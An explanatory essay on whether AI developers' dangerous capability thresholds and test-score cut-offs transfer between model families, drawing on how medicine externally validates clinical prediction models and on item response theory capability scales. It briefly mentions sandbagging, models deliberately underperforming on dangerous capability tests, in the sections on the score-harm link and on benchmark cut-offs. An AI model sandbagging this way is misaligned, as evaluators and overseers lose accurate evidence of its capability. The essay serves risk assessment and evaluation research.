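# Applying dangerous capability thresholds from one AI model family to another

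## What a dangerous capability threshold is and what it takes to move one

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards for a model. These thresholds cover abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided. Companies describe each threshold in words and test their models to judge whether any model has reached it.

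Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Under these policies, the developer judges whether a model has reached the threshold and, if it has, adds safeguards or holds the model back. The developer then usually has to judge whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to deploy. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats the two judgements as separate thresholds. We discuss only the capability threshold here.

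Applying a threshold requires interpreting a test score as evidence about danger. Developers mostly learn to do this on their own model family, a group of models that share a developer and most of a training recipe, such as successive sizes or versions of one product line. A model with a different architecture, training mix or developer might get the same score but pose a different risk. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a risk score from one hospital at another. They check the score through external validation, which means testing a predictor on cases from a different place, time or population than those used to build it.

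### Evaluations, thresholds and cut-offs

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in one hazardous domain. Some evaluations are question sets that a computer can grade in hours, while others need people. In the most direct kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps from an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift.

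Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, shows how specific a threshold defined in words can be. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The model must enable that team to do what, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

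OpenAI calls its highest threshold for cyberattacks Critical. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 did not reach this threshold because its Sol and Terra versions could discover vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but could not complete an autonomous attack on a hardened target. GPT-6 Astra did reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, lists the safeguards added for internal use alone, including encryption of the stored model, monitoring of all the model's tool use, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

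Neither definition contains a score. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff weigh several kinds of evidence together. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew on expert red teaming (specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model), two uplift trials and several automated tests. Developers sometimes use an evaluation as evidence before anyone knows how to interpret its results. For example, OpenAI did not yet have an "indicative threshold" for a worrying result on a simulated laboratory task in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

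Developers fill that gap with a cut-off, the test score that they take to show that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that they can rule this out. Published numerical cut-offs are uncommon, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has one for a threshold on automating AI research. One way a model can reach that threshold is by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a test called CoBench that measures the share of past technical problems inside Anthropic that a model can trace to their root cause, and reports that the company thinks a score of 85% would correspond to a model that could replace its research staff.

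A developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold only once there is proof, or as soon as it can't rule the possibility out. The second standard requires a lower cut-off. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model, based on test results and expert opinion, weeks before the system card rated Astra as Critical. A year earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High biological threshold without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

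### The prediction inside the rule

A developer applies ordinary safeguards to models that score below a cut-off, and adds protections or tests further when a model scores at or above it. This rule is only as reliable as the prediction that models scoring below the cut-off will pose acceptable risk. The score is therefore a risk predictor, which is a measured quantity used to forecast risk. Benchmark scores are the most common risk predictors, and training compute is another.

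Evidence for these predictions is thin. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that estimates of risk from advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and that numerical estimates often come from experts rather than historical data. For CoBench, for example, Mowshowitz gives scores for three models, all Anthropic's: 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. The 85% figure is an estimate, and none of these scores is close enough to it to show what a model at that level could do.

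Anthropic also built the test around its own models by leaving out the tasks that Mythos Preview solves reliably. A model from another developer with the same overall ability would probably struggle with different tasks, including some that Anthropic removed, so it would tend to score higher on the remaining ones. A score of 70% for that model would therefore not be equivalent to the same score for a Claude model.

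More often the cut-off is another model's score. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. A new model passes if it scores consistently below one that its developer has already judged safe enough to release. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the AI research threshold on this basis, because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Similarly, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5's chemical and biological risk, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as the earlier Opus 4.8. Both comparisons were between Anthropic's own models, but the Forum's definition also allows a developer to compare its model with a competitor's.

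The reference model's own clearance also has to be sound, because other models' clearances rely on it. This is harder to establish once tests saturate, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to separate them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company kept its rating of low risk with less confidence than before. Outsiders who want to check a clearance may also need material that the developer has not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

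Others still want to reuse cut-offs, most obviously because a benchmark is cheap to run, while a study with human participants takes experts and time. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depended on human-intensive evaluations to decide that the model was below CB-2. If one developer's study could establish that models below some benchmark score give novices little help, a smaller developer could run the benchmark instead. Outside evaluators, who see models from several companies, also need scores they can compare.

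Regulators need one rule that applies to every developer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for measurable risk tiers, and some proposals rely on training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. Anthropic's June policy proposal (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and also meet a revenue or research spending test. A compute threshold like this applies to every model family because regulators set it that way. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold might make more sense.

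Two developers' thresholds can be compared statistically only if both developers define danger the same way, and often they do not. OpenAI's High biological threshold, as METR quoted it in December 2025, concerns help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent concerns people with low to medium resources, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, and counts expected harm at severe scale. So a score that rules out the outcome in OpenAI's threshold does not rule out the one in Google DeepMind's.

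### From score to harm in two links

Suppose that the outcome is settled. Write S for a model's test score and F for its family. Write C for its latent capability, the ability that the score is supposed to reflect but that nobody observes directly. Y is the outcome, for instance that a person using the model succeeds at a harmless proxy for a step in making a weapon. Probability theory then gives

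P(Y | S, F) = Σ P(Y | C = c, S, F) × P(C = c | S, F),

where the sum runs over all levels of capability c. Now assume that, within each family, Y depends on S only through C: once the capability is known, the score adds nothing to the forecast. S then drops out of the first factor:

P(Y | S, F) = Σ P(Y | C = c, F) × P(C = c | S, F).

The risk at a given score is thus an average of the risks at each level of capability, weighted by how likely a model of that family with that score is to have each level. A cut-off from family A means the same in family B when the risk, P(Y | S, F), is the same for both families near the cut-off. If B's risk there is lower, the cut-off is still safe, but some of B's models will get safeguards they do not need. If B's risk is higher, some of B's models that need safeguards will fall below the cut-off.

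Families can differ in two parts of the formula. The first is the score-to-capability link, P(C | S, F), because the same score may go with more ability in one family than in another. The second is the capability-to-harm link, P(Y | C, F), since equally able models may not be equally useful to someone attempting harm. The example below uses invented figures, with only two levels of capability, high and low, and a cut-off score of 60. In every row, a user of a low-capability model succeeds 2% of the time.

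| Family | Chance that capability is high at a score of 60 | Chance of success if it is high | Risk at a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the cut-off was set | 10% | 30% | 4.8% |
| B, score-to-capability link differs | 30% | 30% | 10.4% |
| B, capability-to-harm link differs | 10% | 60% | 7.8% |
| B, both links differ and offset | 30% | 11% | 4.7% |

In the second row, B's developer might have done weaker elicitation (the prompting, tools, compute and fine-tuning that bring out a model's full ability in a test), so a score of 60 understates B's ability more than A's. In the third, the two models might be equally able, but B's product gives a novice better tools for following its advice. In the last, the cut-off carries over although neither link does, and it would stop carrying over as soon as B's developer improved its elicitation.

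The assumption about Y and S can also fail, most obviously when a model refuses to answer. A model that declines many biology questions will score low on a biology test and will also help its users less, so the low score predicts less harm even at a fixed level of ability. That prediction holds only until somebody gets around the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusals or from sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) before they interpret it as a lack of capability.

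Upstream of both links lies a third, from training inputs to capability. It matters even when two developers run an identical test in an identical way, because by Bayes' rule

P(C | S, F) ∝ P(S | C, F) × P(C | F).

The first factor on the right describes how the test behaves. The second describes how common each level of capability is in the family, which depends on architecture, data and compute. When a test is noisy, a model with a middling score is more likely to be highly capable if its family was trained heavily on biology than if its family saw little of it. A rule based on training compute relies entirely on the link between these inputs and capability, with no test score to correct the estimate.

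### New generations and new wording

F can stand for a model generation as well as a company. A new generation from the same developer can change either link, since architecture, data and tools all change between releases. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with a new kind of ability, such as extended reasoning or operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on the older benchmarks.

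Model 2 shows how much two predictors can differ within one company. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, but it was 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the usual range of general skills. If so, a forecast of the model's research ability based on the general index would have been too low.

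The outcome can also change. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in April and again in July 2026, and its novel-weapons threshold in May. It presented the April change as a clarification. Under the July wording, the AI research threshold is not crossed if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Mowshowitz objects that the novel-weapons wording now covers only replacing scarce experts and leaves out other routes to the same weapon. A cut-off justified under the old wording needs a new argument when the wording changes.

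Judgements also get harder as models approach a threshold. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A developer can allow for such uncertainty by lowering the cut-off by a set amount, called a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy had a fixed safety margin of 6×, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

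## How medicine tests a prediction model in a new population

A clinical prediction model, or predictor for short, is an equation that turns facts about a patient into the probability of an outcome, such as dying in hospital. Doctors often attach a cut-off to it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recommending a biopsy when the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the predictor overestimates the risk, many men will have biopsies they do not need. A capability cut-off for an AI model works the same way, except that a hospital can count how many of its patients turn out to have the disease, so medical statisticians can measure how inaccurate a predictor is in a new place.

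### Internal and external validation

Researchers usually test a prediction model first on patients from the population it was developed on, which is called internal validation. They might fit the model on part of the data and test it on the rest, or use cross-validation, which repeats this until every part has served as the test set. This is meant to catch overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one dataset and will predict badly even for the next patients at the same hospital.

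External validation needs patients from another time, place or kind of care, so randomly splitting one dataset, however large, does not count. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, call a random split a weak form of internal validation, because the two parts of a large dataset differ only by chance. For an AI cut-off, the equivalent of a random split would be to check the cut-off on held-back test questions or held-back training runs of the same model.

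External validation is uncommon even in medicine. A literature review in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* estimated that researchers had externally validated around 14% of clinical prediction models in 2025. Many of these validation studies are small. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, but Debray, Collins and colleagues cite a review of COVID-19 predictors in which 79% of the published validations had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

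### Ranking and calibration

A predictor can be good at ranking patients and bad at stating their risks, so validation studies should report both. The usual measure of ranking, or discrimination, is the c-statistic. Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. The c-statistic is the probability that the predictor gave the higher risk to the patient who had it:

c = P(p_i > p_j | y_i = 1, y_j = 0),

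where p is a patient's predicted risk and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For outcomes of this yes-or-no kind it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, so many papers call it the AUC or AUROC.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio,

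O/E = Σ y_i / Σ p_i,

which divides the number of patients who had the outcome by the number the predictor led one to expect. Below 1, the predictor overestimates risk on average. Statisticians also measure the average error on the scale of log odds, where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. They fit

logit P(y = 1) = a + logit(p)

to the new patients, and the intercept a is the calibration-in-the-large. It is 0 when the predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. An intercept of −0.52, for instance, multiplies the odds by e^−0.52, or about 0.59, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% really has a risk of about 13%.

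Predictions can be right on average and still be too extreme or too timid. To find out, statisticians let the data choose a multiplier as well:

logit P(y = 1) = d + b × logit(p).

Here b is the calibration slope, which equals 1 when the predictions are spread correctly and falls below 1 when they are too extreme. If d is 0 and b is 0.5, patients with predicted risks of 10% and 90% have actual risks of 25% and 75%.

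The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot detect an error that doesn't change that order. A cut-off is very sensitive to such an error. The table below uses invented figures for two hospitals with six patients each, which use the same predictor and the same cut-off, a predicted risk of 50%.

| Hospital | Predicted risks, patients without the outcome | Predicted risks, patients with the outcome | Expected | Observed | O/E | c-statistic | Caught by the cut-off |
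|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30% | 70%, 80%, 90% | 3.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 5%, 10%, 15% | 20%, 30%, 40% | 1.2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |

The ranking is perfect in both hospitals, but at B the cut-off misses every patient it should catch and would need to be between 15% and 20%. Pooling the twelve patients also makes the ranking imperfect (the c-statistic drops to 0.94), because a patient at A who stayed well has a higher predicted risk (30%) than a patient at B who did not (20%). A relative capability assessment that compares models from two developers can fail in the same way. The test might order each developer's models correctly, but a constant offset between the developers could still cause it to rank the safer of two models as more dangerous.

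Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, tested a published model for predicting type 2 diabetes within six years on 15,464 people from a hospital's health-check programme. Its AUC was 0.89, better than the 0.77 its developers had reported. But the ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) was 0.47, so fewer than half of the expected cases appeared. Diabetes was rarer in the new group, at 2.84 new cases per 1,000 person-years against 9.57 in the original one. Re-estimating the baseline risk raised O/E to 1.02 and barely changed the AUC.

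### Patients differ between hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues attribute failures like this to differences in patient populations, differences in measurement procedures, and changes in both over time. Populations vary even among hospitals with the same admission criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

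The c-statistic also depends on how varied a population's patients are. Even a sound equation can score lower when patients closely resemble each other, because they are harder to rank. One study tested 104 predictors of cardiovascular disease on outside data, and the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, which suggests that about a third of the drop came from more uniform patients. The same probably applies to AI benchmarks. A test that easily separates small models from large ones may do poorly at ranking five frontier models of nearly equal ability.

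During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had an unusual chance to test one prediction model in many places. The Wang clinical model predicts whether a patient with the disease will die in hospital. Van Calster and colleagues report its results in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, taken from *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022). Each prediction interval gives the range in which the result for one new group should fall.

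| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O/E | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

On average the model predicted too many deaths, and its predictions were much too extreme. The whole interval for the slope lies below 1, so a new hospital would know which way to correct it. It would not know which way to correct the predicted number of deaths, because the interval for O/E runs from a quarter of that number to nearly twice that number.

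An average correction could therefore make a dangerous underestimate worse. If a hospital with a true O/E of 1.89 multiplied every predicted risk by 0.65 to match the pooled result, it would see 2.9 times as many deaths as predicted, up from 1.89 times. The same would apply to an average adjustment for "other developers' models" if model families differ from each other as much as these hospitals did.

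### Scanners, clinicians and definitions differ too

Two hospitals can record the same quantity differently, for example because they buy equipment from different manufacturers or order tests at different points in a patient's care. Some of a model's inputs are also matters of opinion. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, includes the clinician's judgement that no other diagnosis is more likely. Two clinicians assessing the same patient often disagree about this. In studies, their agreement is about 0.5 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

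A classifier for hip fractures shows how much of a model's apparent performance can come from the measurement process. Its developers trained a neural network on 17,587 X-rays from several sites and tested it on a random set of other patients, where it had a c-statistic of 0.78. Then they compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on hospital process variables, including the scanner's model and manufacturer and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

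At the original hospitals, the scanner and the order priority carried information about who had a fracture, so a random split could not expose the problem. Much of that information would be missing at a hospital that used one scanner for everyone. Similarly, a benchmark score could track something that accompanies dangerous ability in one model family but is unrelated to it in another.

Van Calster and colleagues warn that better measurements can make a prediction model perform worse, so a hospital with better equipment than the original may still have these problems. Random error in an input weakens its apparent link to the outcome, so a regression equation gives that input less weight. Luijken and colleagues point out that such an equation can still predict correctly if the amount of error stays the same.

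Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory's readings of a blood marker contain as much random error as there is real variation among patients. A patient who reads 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points above it in truth, and the equation gives each measured point half the weight that a true point deserves. In general, for a normally distributed input and error, the weight shrinks by about

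λ = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the error),

which is one half here. Now a second hospital buys a machine with no random error. Its patient who reads 10 points above average really is 10 points above, but the old equation still treats the patient as if the figure were 5. High risks come out too low and low risks too high, with a calibration slope near 2. The second hospital would also rank its patients better than the first one did, so somebody who looked only at the c-statistic would think that the predictor had improved.

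For a cut-off near the top of the scale, this error is unsafe because it underestimates the risk just below the cut-off. The same could happen if a developer used a less noisy dangerous capability evaluation with a cut-off that another developer had fitted to noisy scores. Models just below the cut-off would then be riskier than the original data suggested.

In simulations with a million cases each, Luijken and colleagues found that adding a fixed amount to every measurement made the average prediction inaccurate but barely changed the AUC. Adding random noise lowered the AUC as well.

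### Predictors go out of date

EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its predictions became less accurate between 2001 and 2011, according to records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%, a ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) of 0.73. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, an O/E of 0.37. The patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so EuroSCORE predicted higher risks for them, but surgery and anaesthesia had improved. A cut-off at a predicted risk of 7% would have been above the average prediction at the start and below it at the end.

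The c-statistic did not reveal the problem, because it moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. From 2003 to 2012, models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals likewise ranked patients about as well as ever but increasingly overestimated their risk. This happened with every type of algorithm the researchers tried, including neural networks.

A prediction model can also become wrong because doctors act on its predictions. If they treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will have the outcome and the predictions will look too high. Nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the treatment. AI developers who add safeguards to every model above a cut-off will face the same problem when they try to check the cut-off against what happens after release.

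### A sepsis alert with a fixed cut-off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis predictor from Epic Systems, which sells medical records software. The predictor recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. Epic recommended a cut-off of 6, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

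Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the predictor on 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. With the cut-off at 6, the software raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

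The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US one and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened, when a prediction is of little use because the clinician has already noticed the illness. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

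The same cut-off also produced different alert rates from one month to the next. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a cut-off of 6 around the arrival of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer but sicker patients. The total number of alerts rose by 43% despite the drop in patients. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

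In two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues found that an alert at a score of 6 came within the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure was about 41%, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. These percentages are hard to compare with Michigan's because the two teams used different time windows and definitions of sepsis.

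A later study avoids that difficulty. In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all fine-tuned it. They used one definition of sepsis throughout and looked for the cutoff score that would catch 60% of cases at each health system.

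| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one at all four systems. But Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer, and probably far fewer, with Emory's cut-off of 37. Some of the variation between systems may come from the fine-tuning, which gave each system a slightly different equation, but the study had no untuned version for comparison. The study also suggests other causes. The predictor did better where sepsis tended to begin sooner after arrival and a larger share of cases began in the emergency department. It did worse at the two systems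 made up only of specialist referral centres, whose patients were more complex.

### Similar patients and different ones

An external validation may test either reproducibility or transportability, which Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2014) distinguish in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. A predictor is reproducible if it works on new patients from the same population, and transportable if it works on patients from a different but related population. Good performance at a second hospital may therefore show little about transportability if the patients there closely resemble the original ones.

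To tell which, they fit a second equation to predict, from a patient's characteristics and outcome, whether the patient belongs to the original sample or the new one. If its c-statistic is close to 0.5, the two samples are almost indistinguishable and the study has tested only reproducibility.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues tested an equation that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Doctors use such equations to spare low-risk patients further tests. This one was developed on a sample of 1,295 primary care patients, then tested on three other samples.

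| Sample | Patients with a clot | c-statistic for telling the sample from the original | c-statistic of the predictor | Calibration-in-the-large | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, primary care | 22% | | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, primary care | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| 2, primary care | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| 3, secondary care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

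The predictions were clearly too high in sample 1, whose patients were almost the same as the original ones. In sample 2, whose patients were much less similar, they were almost exactly right on average. Similarity in the recorded characteristics was therefore a poor guide to calibration, probably because something that the equation left out also affected the risk. In sample 3 the predictions were too low, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 32%. Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error for a rule that sends low-risk patients home. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues still thought that the predictor transported reasonably well to sample 3 once its intercept and slope were re-estimated.

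Trying an AI cut-off on the next version of the same product line mostly tests reproducibility. A trial gives much evidence about transport only if it uses another developer's models or a version with a substantially different design. All three published CoBench scores discussed earlier come from Anthropic's models, so even a perfect fit among them would leave transport untested. The thrombosis results also give a reason not to rely on resemblance alone, since two model families might have near-identical profiles on public benchmarks and still differ in risk at the same score.

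Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated. A single study describes one place at one time, and even good, consistent results at dozens of varied hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next one or in later years. There is no scientific basis for declaring a model valid once its c-statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, as some researchers do. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital run its own validation of a model before adopting it, monitor the results afterwards and update the model when calibration worsens.

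### Model families are few, and people design them

AI developers could follow the same advice. A company that wants to use another company's threshold could first run a small uplift trial on one of its own models that scores near that threshold, and repeat the trial after a major change in training or tools. It would also have to write down what it expects to happen at that score, because most published thresholds don't include a predicted probability, and the ratio of observed to expected results can't be calculated without one.

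The statistics are harder to apply to AI, because each test score describes a model rather than a person. Each patient in a hospital has their own predicted risk, so one hospital supplies thousands of points along the scale. In an uplift trial, all the participants who use the same AI model share a single score. A trial with 500 of them might measure the risk at that score precisely enough to show whether the borrowed prediction is too high or too low there, but it could not estimate a calibration slope, which requires several models with different scores. If each model counts as one case, the rule of thumb for sample size would require at least 100 models that proved dangerous and 100 that did not.

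Prediction intervals also rest on the assumption that the next case comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, which for the COVID-19 model means that the next hospital is another draw from the same pool as the first 24. This assumption may not hold for AI model families, because a handful of companies design the leading ones and learn from each other's methods. Past differences between families might overstate how much the next one will differ if its developer has copied existing methods, or badly understate it if the developer has changed the architecture. Data from more families would narrow the interval but would not remove this uncertainty.

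Basing a cut-off on an AI benchmark score can change what the score means. The developer knows which benchmarks matter and can train on similar material, and the model may underperform on purpose. The medical cases above have no close parallel to this.

The hip fracture researchers had to match patients statistically to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patient, because nobody had X-rayed every patient on every machine. An AI evaluator with access to a model can avoid this problem by running identical copies of it through two developers' test procedures. Any difference in average scores beyond random variation between runs must then come from the procedures.

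## Placing models from different developers on one capability scale

Trying a cut-off on another developer's models requires a way to compare them with the original ones. Raw scores are often not enough, because developers report different tests and 70% on an easy test indicates less capability than 70% on a hard one. Item response theory is a statistical method for this problem. Educational testers use it to estimate students' ability and exam questions' difficulty on one scale, using only the record of which students answered which questions correctly. AI evaluators use the same method with models in place of students.

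### How overlapping tests produce one scale

The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. The central equation is

expected score = logistic(a_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the faster scores rise with capability around that point.

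All of these quantities are unknown, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three scores or fewer. Item response theory normally uses results on individual questions, but the ECI uses each benchmark's average score because question-by-question results are not available for many benchmarks.

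The invented example below has three models from developer A, one from developer B, and two tests.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50% | 12% |
| A2 | 73% | 50% |
| A3 | 62% | not taken |
| B1 | not taken | 62% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so let test 1 have difficulty 0 and slope 1. (Ho and colleagues did the same with a benchmark called WinoGrande.) A model's capability is then the log odds of its score on test 1, which gives 0 for A1, 1 for A2 and 0.5 for A3. On test 2, the log odds are −2 for A1 and 0 for A2. A2 is one unit more capable than A1 and its log odds are 2 higher, so the slope of test 2 is 2. A2 scored 50%, so the difficulty of test 2 equals A2's capability, 1. B1's score of 62% on test 2 has log odds of 0.5, so 2 × (C − 1) = 0.5 and its capability C is 1.25. A3 and B1 got the same score on different tests, but B1 is 0.75 units more capable and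 should get about 78% on test 1.

A1 and A2 took both tests, so their results link the two. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that this method works especially well for AI because a model can take every test, which is rarely possible for a student.

Both linking models came from developer A, however, so B1's place on the scale depends on test 2 being as hard for B's models as for A's. If B had trained its models on similar questions, and the difficulty of test 2 for them was only 0.5, B1's capability would be 0.75 and its lead over A3 would shrink by two-thirds. An error of this size matters at the frontier, where in late 2025 Ho and colleagues put the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, or four or five months of progress at the rate they measured.

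Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, however, the intervals depend on the modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. A safety margin of, say, five points might therefore allow for quite different amounts of danger at 130 and at 160.

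### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses item response theory to compare American and Chinese models. It works with single tasks and leaves out the slope:

P(model i solves task j) = logistic(θ_i − δ_j),

where θ is a model's capability and δ is a task's difficulty. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run it. CAISI fitted the equation to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. These covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each field had equal weight.

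On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. So if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about 75%, and if V4 Pro has a 10% chance, Opus 4.6 should have about 25%. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

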